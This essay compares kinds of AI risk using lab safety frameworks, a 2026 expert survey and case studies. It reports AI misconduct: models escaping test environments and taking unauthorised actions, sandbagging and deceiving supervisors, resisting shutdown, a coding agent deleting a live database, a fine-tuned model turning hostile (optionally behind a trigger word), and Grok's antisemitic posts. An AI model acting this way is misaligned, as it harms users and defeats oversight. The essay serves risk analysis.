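### Why misuse is easier to measure

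The three Tracked Categories in April 2025 were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The biological and cyber categories mostly concern people using a model to attack others. Testers can measure that risk fairly directly because they can play the attacker and only have to find out what the model can do.

In biology, for example, OpenAI sets the High threshold where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what tools from 2021 would provide. Experts can grade the model's answers to technical questions. Researchers can also run what Shah and colleagues call human uplift trials, which measure how well people carry out a difficult task with a model's help. Comparing their results with those of a group without the model shows how much the model adds.

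Tests for misalignment also have to show what a model would do when nobody asks it to misbehave. OpenAI defines two of the relevant risks in terms of both "ability and propensity". One is *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use. The other is undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or models that supervise it. A model that does badly on a test for dangerous skills may lack those skills or may be hiding them. Its own intentions can therefore spoil a test of its knowledge in a way that an attacker's intentions don't.

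In April 2025 OpenAI listed both of these only as Research Categories, which it studies because they could contribute to severe harm, even though they don't meet the five conditions. The same list included long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown). OpenAI had previously grouped long-range autonomy and autonomous replication with self-improvement under the heading Model Autonomy. It moved them to the research list because it thought its accounts of how they would cause harm were not yet mature enough.

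The two lists don't exactly separate misuse from misalignment. Nuclear and radiological capabilities were also on the research list, even though people could misuse them. Secrecy makes these capabilities hard to study. Self-improvement was a Tracked Category partly because very fast progress could make AI harder to control.

Research status still had consequences. A model with long-range autonomy and a High or Critical capability in any Tracked Category needed a report on its safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI treated misalignment partly as something that makes a model's capabilities more dangerous. This makes sense for a model that can do little harm on its own, but it also means misalignment could move up the list just because someone invented a better test.

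### Incidents and revisions in 2026

By the summer of 2026, developers had evidence from real incidents as well as tests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task.

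Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks in August.

These incidents support DeepMind's decision to plan for AI as an adversary, even if hurting people was not the goal of any of the models. A model that breaks out of a test environment to finish a task has got round a safeguard, which a random fault rarely does. However, the reports describe break-ins and unauthorised actions, not harm anywhere near OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths.

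OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two signs of growing risk. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The other was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On the same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, and that its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%.

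Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, OpenAI's first for any model. The threshold it described closely matched the 2025 definition. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

That ability is dangerous in the hands of a criminal, and a misaligned model would also need it to escape from its developer. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that a model with both cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's monitoring, which could then fail to catch every other risk. Misuse and misalignment can therefore become more dangerous together, even if only one is easy to test for.

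By November OpenAI was planning for both misuse and misalignment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes defences for three stages of a model's life. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When employees start to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, it tries to protect against "misuse and misalignment at scale".

### The risks OpenAI lists under the EU Code

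The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the most capable models, and companies that follow it assess what the EU calls systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it complies, lists four:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections
- loss of control, meaning that people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model

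Unlike the 2025 research list, this list puts loss of control on the same level as weapons and hacking. It also includes manipulation, which OpenAI doesn't yet know how to assess well. The company thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release, and it calls most of its levels for loss of control exploratory. Under OpenAI's own five conditions, these difficulties could have kept both risks off the main list.

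| | Shah and colleagues | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the list sorts | Causes of harm | Capabilities | Kinds of risk |
| Threshold for harm | No figure, but excludes harm that happens regularly | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses, from one incident |
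| People as adversaries | Misuse | Mainly biological, chemical and cyber capabilities | Mainly weapons, hacking and manipulation |
| AI as an adversary | Misalignment | Self-improvement tracked; several related capabilities only under research | Loss of control |
| Ordinary errors | Set aside | No separate category | No separate category, though the weapons category includes accidents |

The last column has by far the lowest stated threshold. A single fault in widely used medical software could kill more than 50 people, so the size of the harm can't explain why ordinary errors have no category of their own. The list may leave them out because it covers risks from the most capable models, while many errors depend on how a hospital or power company uses a model. Laws on medical devices and faulty products may already apply to those uses.

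OpenAI also counts some independent actions by an AI as loss of control if they would be murder, assault, extortion or theft when done by a person. These crimes normally require intent, so an AI that killed patients because of a unit error would not obviously fit that part of the definition. It might still count as loss of control if nobody could reliably direct it or shut it down.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

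In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he also named serious economic disruption as a risk.

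The November essay announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

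Better alignment makes a model less likely to act against its makers' wishes, while better security makes it harder for someone else to steal the model and change it. Shah and colleagues note that people who obtain a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with a little extra training, which would let them turn a stolen model into a hostile one.

Anthropic also held back general releases of its most capable new models because of misuse. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei said that the classifiers the company uses to detect misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

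Amodei said no incident had prompted the November training delay, so it was closer to the precaution that Shah and colleagues recommend for severe harm. The pause Anthropic disclosed in September had followed incidents, which fitted DeepMind's description of observing harm and then responding.

Anthropic reassigned staff as well as changing its schedule. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had already shifted dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

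These decisions are better evidence of a company's priorities than a list of risks, because they took time and staff. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the decisions don't show that Anthropic ranks misuse above misalignment or the reverse, since it delayed something for each. They also don't show that ordinary errors matter less to society, because Anthropic can decide when to train or release a model but not whether a hospital installs a cut-off on its insulin pumps.

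In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and says Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small.

This criticism matters more for misalignment than for misuse. Anthropic can hire people to try to get past a misuse classifier and release the model when they fail often enough. It has no equally direct way to find out whether a model that behaves well in every test would still behave well with much more power. Anthropic has said that it may extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

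## The case against ranking by type

All of these rankings sort dangers into types and compare the types. Some researchers object that real disasters usually have several kinds of cause, and that the incentives behind them can matter more than any single fault. If so, a type's place in a ranking may depend mostly on how the analyst classified the mixed cases.

Suppose bugs in insulin software and attacks on it cause 100 deaths. Bugs alone cause 30 of them, attackers cause 20 without exploiting a bug, and attackers cause the other 50 by exploiting one. An analyst who counts those 50 as malice gets 70 deaths from malice and 30 from errors. Another analyst counts them as errors and gets 80 from errors and 20 from malice. The two agree on every fact but rank the types in opposite orders.

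They could avoid the dispute by asking how many deaths each remedy would prevent. Removing every bug would save 80 people, and stopping every attacker would save 70. These figures add up to 150 because both include the 50 mixed cases, which either remedy would prevent. Once the bugs were gone, stopping the attackers would save only 20 more people, so the value of work on one type depends on what people have already done about the others.

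### Three explanations of one crash

In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

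The same crash appears twice in Turchin and Denkenberger's survey of AI disasters, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They first cite it as an example of human error, because the safety driver wasn't watching the road. They then argue that accidents usually combine errors at several levels, but that most have a main contributor, which prevention should focus on. They say that in this case the AI clearly needed to get better at recognising pedestrians.

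That conclusion is doubtful if the car had detected the victim in time. The death could count as the driver's error, a technical fault, or a deliberate choice engineers made under commercial pressure. Advice to focus on the main contributor is useful only when investigators can agree what it was.

### Structural causes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that people who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents look only at the last step in a chain of causes, which is the person who misused a system or the system that malfunctioned. They want analysts to also consider structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that made that step likely.

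They distinguish the two views by asking what would have happened if one person or organisation had acted differently. If a more patient engineer would have prevented the harm, it makes sense to focus on engineers. In many situations, though, the risk would have been about the same. They compare these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

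For example, five companies might each sell insulin software to 200 hospitals. All five skip a year-long trial because hospitals buy whichever new version comes out first. If one company ran the trial, its customers would switch to the other four, and all 1,000 hospitals would still use untested software. A law requiring the trial would reduce that number to zero. Any deaths would come from ordinary bugs, but persuading one company to run the trial would not prevent them.

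AI can also create dangerous incentives without malfunctioning. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. Better data analysis might allow one country to find another's hidden missiles and submarines. The second country might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim to know how plausible this is. They compare it to a disputed theory about the First World War, in which interlocking railway timetables pushed governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.

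Competition also affects how much risk people accept. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence policymaker Bob Work, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. An accident with such a weapon might look like a coding error, but better programmers would remove only part of the risk. A regulator can impose the same rule on everyone within a country, but no authority can do so across countries. Governments have sometimes agreed to common rules by treaty, as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

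The structural argument can be applied too widely. Every engineer has an employer and every army has rivals, so an analyst could find a structural cause for almost any disaster and rank structure first every time. Asking whether changing one person's behaviour would have prevented the harm guards against this. A nurse who sabotages an insulin pump to kill a patient isn't responding to the market, and stopping that nurse would prevent the death. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves present structure as an addition to misuse and accidents, not a replacement for them.

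### Sorting by responsibility

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to whole societies by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were united, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from safety engineers, who use branching diagrams of possible failures to check that they haven't missed any. Critch and Russell found Yampolskiy's classification useful but incomplete, because it assumes that the creators of a system share one intention. When systems built for different purposes interact, there may be no shared intention to compare the result with.

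Their six types appear below. The comparison in the last column is not theirs.

| Type | What happens | Nearest of the three causes |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Systems from many organisations interact, and nobody is mainly responsible | None |
| Bigger than expected | A system affects far more of society than its creators foresaw | Sometimes an error, sometimes none |
| Worse than expected | A system meant to do good on a large scale does harm | Usually a misspecified goal |
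| Wilful indifference | The creators don't care about the harm their system does | A misspecified goal that people choose to keep |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals use or alter AI to do harm | Hostile design or misuse |
| State weaponisation | Governments use AI in war or to oppress people | Hostile design or misuse |

The "flash crash" of 2010 is an example of diffused responsibility. Each trading program could have done what its owner wanted, but the interaction between programs from many companies took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

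Wilful indifference is harder to fit into the three causes. Critch and Russell imagine a company, X-corp, whose software automatically tries out changes and keeps those that attract users. Some of these changes attract users by getting people to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but changing a profitable strategy never seems convenient. Outside auditors find no proof of wrongdoing because nobody can understand how the software makes its choices.

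At first, X-corp has a misspecified goal. Once its managers have heard the complaints and carried on, "mistake" no longer describes the problem well, though they still don't want to hurt anyone. Research on writing better goals won't help much if the company is happy with its current goal. Critch and Russell recommend industry standards, outside inspection and AI systems that inspectors can understand.

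Their classification has its own borderline cases. They suggest that Tay, a Microsoft chatbot notorious for hate speech, might belong under "worse than expected" or perhaps under criminal weaponisation. They also warn that a classification can cover every case without being useful, as it would if it sorted disasters by whether the day of the month was a prime number. In their view, a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful remedies.

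Turchin and Denkenberger raise a different problem for a single ranking. They sorted several dozen ways AI might cause extinction or the end of civilisation by the AI's power and by whose actions were responsible, and found that different types of catastrophe dominate at different levels of power. Their examples for limited systems include a wrong command to a robot army, while those for an AI that has taken over the world include the pursuit of a goal unrelated to human values. Someone could therefore consistently rank human error first for weak systems and misspecified goals first for very powerful ones.

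Some of their scenarios also fit more than one of the usual types. A government might build an AI computer virus to attack an enemy's infrastructure, and the virus might later damage systems worldwide by accident. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probabilities of their scenarios to future work, so their classification doesn't support any particular order.

### A sign reversed by accident

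Yampolskiy's example of a cancer-curing system with one sign reversed was imaginary, but a similar fault occurred at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book passages in a positive and happy way. People read four continuations and picked the best. A second model learned to predict their choices and scored each text. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to produce text that scored higher.

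A model that pursues only the score can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. The researchers prevented this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model's language. For a continuation *y* of a passage *x*, the reward was:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) ÷ ρ(y|x)]

Here *r* is the score, π is the probability the new model gives the text, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Gibberish is very unlikely under the original model, so a new model that often produces it receives a large penalty.

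While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues say that reversing the reward would usually have produced incoherent text. This makes sense if the bug reversed the whole of R, including the penalty, because training would then reward the model for drifting away from normal language. Reversing the penalty separately cancelled that effect, so training pushed the model towards low scores while the penalty still kept its language natural.

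The invented figures below show why both reversals mattered. For simplicity, each text has a fixed penalty, and training favours the text with the highest total.

| Text | Score | Penalty | No bug | Whole reward reversed | Only penalty reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and cheerful | 2 | 1 | **1** | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Fluent and offensive | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −2 | **2** |
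| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −11 | **11** | **9** | −9 |

Either reversal alone makes gibberish the best choice, but together they favour fluent text of the kind that people rated worst. The instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, however innocent the opening passage. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

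Because of a coding error, a model's makers trained it to do the opposite of what they wanted. An analyst who sorts by cause would call this an error, and one who sorts by the model's behaviour might call it misalignment.

The same project also produced a misspecified goal without any bug. The researchers trained another version of GPT-2 to write summaries, and told the judges to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. After training on 60,000 human judgements, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the original. The judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues think some judges may have checked mainly for copying because it was quick.

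The two problems needed different remedies. For the reversed signs, Ziegler and colleagues suggest something like the cord Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line, which anyone rating the texts could have used to halt the training. It wouldn't have helped with the summaries, because the judges liked the copied ones. For unclear tasks like summarizing, they suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best of four.

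### A sign reversed on purpose

In 2022, researchers who used AI to design drugs deliberately reversed the part of its scoring that penalised toxicity, so that it looked for toxic molecules. They published the result as a warning and withheld operational detail. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a system. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so the experiment didn't establish how toxic they were.

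This was almost the same kind of change as OpenAI's bug, but it calls for different precautions. An emergency cord is no use against people who want the reversed result. Developers can limit who has access to a powerful model and its scoring, but that wouldn't have prevented the mistake at OpenAI, where the programmers were authorized to change the code.

The experiment also shows that a deliberate change isn't always malicious. These researchers wanted to prevent harm, but someone else could make the same change to cause it.

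### Insecure code and hostile models

Training a model on bad code can have much stranger effects than making it write bad code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they call *emergent misalignment*, which they first reported in February 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asked for help and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

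After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to grade the answers for harm. The retrained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave people, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

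The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for security flaws, for instance to teach a class about them. Models trained on these examples didn't develop similar hostility, and neither did models trained on secure code, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters, because giving flawed code to someone who trusts it looks malicious, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it doesn't.

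This result is hard to assign to any one type. A company might carelessly collect insecure code and train a model on it, and other people's coding errors would then lead to misalignment. An attacker might plant the same examples on purpose, and could arrange for the hostility to appear only when a message contains a certain word, as Betley and colleagues did in one experiment. The result also doesn't look much like a misspecified goal, since they describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal.

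Another comparison supports keeping some types separate. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests helped people who asked for something harmful but didn't become broadly hostile. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests, yet gave harmful answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful. A company that tested only for misuse could easily miss the second problem.

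The experiment is better evidence that types can combine than that they often do. Betley and colleagues used synthetic training data and mostly measured models' text output, and they warn that their tests may not predict harm in practice. They also cite a study in which at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. A few bugs in a large collection would probably not cause it, and an attacker using this method might have to supply most of the examples.

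### Grok's antisemitic posts

A case outside the laboratory is even harder to classify. On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours.

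xAI ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible and blamed three. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values, and to go along with extremist views already in a conversation.

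Even on this account, the incident combines several types. A coding error restored the instructions, which gave Grok a badly chosen goal. Users also contributed, and Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting, so manipulation by users can't be the whole explanation.

Other accounts give more weight to deliberate choices. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This instruction was new, not an old one restored by accident. Czopek also thinks Grok's training probably played a part. The Decoder links the incident to Musk's efforts to build his own political views into Grok.

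xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Its experiments could show that the posts depended on the three instructions, but not that the model had no part in them. A different model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler. The company also had a reason to prefer an explanation in which a faulty update was to blame, since the alternatives involved its own policies or training.

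Two months earlier, Grok had started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Gold notes in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that xAI blamed that episode on a "rogue employee". If both explanations are true, one episode was tampering and the other a coding error, and a ranking by type would separate them. Yet in both cases a change to Grok reached the public before anyone stopped it, and careful testing of every change could have helped.

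After the July incident, xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published Grok's new instructions. Publishing them helps outsiders notice bad instructions, whether someone wrote them by mistake, on purpose or to gain more users.

### When the type still matters

People who rank by type can reply that categories don't need sharp boundaries. Doctors distinguish infections from injuries, even though a wound can become infected, because the two need different treatments. Types of AI risk are likewise useful when they call for different remedies. Grouping risks by remedy, as Google DeepMind does, also meets Critch and Russell's standard for a useful classification.

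The two cases of reversed signs support this reply best. OpenAI needed to notice a mistake that nobody wanted, while the drug researchers warned about people who might want the dangerous result. The models in Betley and colleagues' study also support it, because a refusal test that catches one problem can miss the other. But the reply doesn't help much with Grok, where several types of failure may have contributed and many of the same checks would apply to all of them. It also fits the Uber crash badly, since better software or a more attentive driver would not have removed the commercial pressure.

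Ranking by type can also undervalue remedies that work against several types. Suppose an independent limit on insulin doses would prevent half of the 100 deaths in the earlier example, whatever their cause, saving 50 people. An analyst who counted the mixed cases as malice and considered the limit only as a remedy for errors would credit it with saving 15. Comparing remedies directly avoids this mistake, although some remedies for one danger can make another worse.

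## How likely each type is

Researchers can't estimate the likelihood of AI catastrophes by counting past ones, so they have asked experts for estimates, collected records of smaller incidents and tested how current models behave. Most of this evidence uses categories that only partly match hostile design, errors and misspecified goals, so cases that mix these types are a problem here too.

### A survey of 272 experts

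*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. The core team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, asked 272 specialists in 37 countries to judge 24 risks over the period from late 2025 to late 2030.

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. In October, and again in November, they saw how the group had answered, read the anonymous explanations and could change their ratings. The method lets experts learn from each other without deferring to the most famous among them, and it can expose disagreements that come only from a misunderstood definition. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

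Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, giving more points to the levels they thought more likely. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
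| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

An expert might give 10 points to negligible harm, 25 to minor, 35 to substantial, 20 to severe and 10 to catastrophic. That expert thinks the risk has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Weighted by those points, the average severity is 2.95 on the five-point scale.

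The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are, with no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

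### What the experts estimated

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The table shows the risks most directly related to the three types. The researchers did not make the matches in its second column.

| Risk in the survey | Closest type | Experts in the field | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
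|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Hostile by design, and misuse | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | Misspecified goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| False information | Errors | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Errors | 127 | 5–18% | 5–10% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Any of the three | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | Sometimes hostile by design | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
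| Competitive dynamics | None | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

The 17% figure for misalignment is its probability after mitigations plus the 8 points by which mitigations lowered it. The ranges are based on what Saeri and colleagues say about the whole list. Neither of the two risks closest to coding errors is among the five that stayed above 10% after mitigations. A fall of 8 points was among the four largest, so lack of robustness can't have started much above 18%.

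On these figures, people who use AI as a weapon are more likely to cause a catastrophe than misaligned systems are. But the gap is only about four points, and the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, includes the figure for misalignment. That interval reflects only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so it doesn't account for the chance that the experts are all wrong in the same direction.

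Errors probably rank third without mitigations, but the range for lack of robustness is too wide to be sure. False information here means falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, as when a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose. The interval for false information, from 8.9% to 18.1%, also includes the estimate for misalignment. With mitigations, the order of misalignment and errors is even less certain.

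In another question, all 272 experts chose from the full list up to three risks that concerned them most, which avoids the problem of different people rating different risks. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. This supports ranking deliberate harm near the top, but the experts agreed little, since nearly three quarters of them did not pick the most common choice.

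Ranking risks by average severity gives a different order from ranking them by the chance of catastrophe. False information ranked fifth for average severity and misalignment fell outside the top five, even though the experts thought misalignment was more likely to be catastrophic. The orders can differ because the average treats the steps between severity levels as equal. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of doing negligible or catastrophic harm. Anyone estimating expected harm would treat those two risks very differently.

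The experts' written comments suggest that misalignment is more like the second case. Some thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others found it implausible with current designs. One took a middle view and expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a target such as profit or user engagement, to cause a series of smaller harms. Another expert thought lack of robustness would most likely lead to poor decisions in places such as hospitals and banks, but could still imagine a catastrophe if fragile AI ran national infrastructure or defence systems with no backup.

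Mitigations lowered the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks by 9 points and the one for competitive dynamics by 10. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into these falls. The experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already started, but a high estimate also has more room to fall.

The surveyed experts thought that users and the general public were most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governments had the most responsibility for preventing harm. They agreed much more on these points than on the chance of catastrophe.

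### How far to trust the percentages

The 24 categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under weapons or under dangerous capabilities, which covers abilities that might do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Sabotage of insulin software would fit better under a separate category for attacks on AI systems. A coup might fit under power centralization, but that category also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so its 18% isn't comparable with Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over 30 years.

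Experts also had to decide where mixed cases belonged. One gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a live database, similar to what Replit's agent did to Jason Lemkin's database. This expert counted it as misalignment because the agent was pursuing a subtask that conflicted with what its user wanted. Someone who thought the agent was merely confused would count the same event as a lack of robustness. If many experts classified such cases as misalignment, the survey would overstate misalignment and understate errors.

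Readers also can't add the percentages together, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same event. The experts didn't estimate the combined probability.

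The choice of experts may have raised the numbers. Some experts nominated themselves, and of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 took part. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers. Each expert rated the risks in their own field, which they may have chosen because they thought it important. This bias changes the ranking only if specialists in one danger exaggerate more than specialists in another, and nobody has measured that.

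The definition of a catastrophe matters at least as much. A risk could reach the top level through financial losses alone. If AI-assisted fraud cost $21 billion a year for five years, an expert who added up the losses could call it a catastrophe even though nobody died. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial of the survey because some risks already do more damage than that every year. They also doubt that the different kinds of harm at the same level are equally severe, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

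The financial threshold probably raises some types' chances of qualifying more than others'. Cyberattacks and widespread software faults can easily cost a lot of money without killing many people, whereas the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from misalignment would kill everyone. The survey puts both kinds of outcome at the top level, which has no upper limit and would also have to include any outcome worse than extinction.

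Other panels have used much stricter definitions and given much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments in which forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. One tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths. The survey's 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is 60 times the top of that range. A large difference is reasonable, because far more events could cost $100 billion than could kill a tenth of humanity. Grey and Segerie also reserve "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's people, so the word can describe events of very different sizes in different papers.

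But the definition may not explain the whole gap. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Specialists know more about AI, while superforecasters may be better at turning knowledge into probabilities. For risks with no precedent, neither group has a record that would show which to trust. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but estimates of 2% and 20% would also meet that standard.

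An average can also hide wide disagreement. If 80 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and 20 put it at 80%, the average is 20%, an estimate none of them gave. In the actual estimates, experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, where they have little history to guide them.

The experts also gave their final answers in November 2025, before models from several companies escaped from test environments and before OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Their estimates are now a year old, and the field changes a great deal in a year. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, described the estimates to Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* as "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now", which seems about right. The survey is reasonable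 evidence that no type is negligible, but the differences between types are too small and depend too much on definitions to support a firm ranking.

### Records of past incidents

A record of real events avoids some of these problems. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm. According to Grey and Segerie, it had more than 1,000 by September 2025, including crashes of self-driving cars, biased hiring decisions and leaks of personal data. MIT's AI Incident Tracker connects more than 1,400 incidents to different kinds of risk, as MIT Sloan reported in June 2026.

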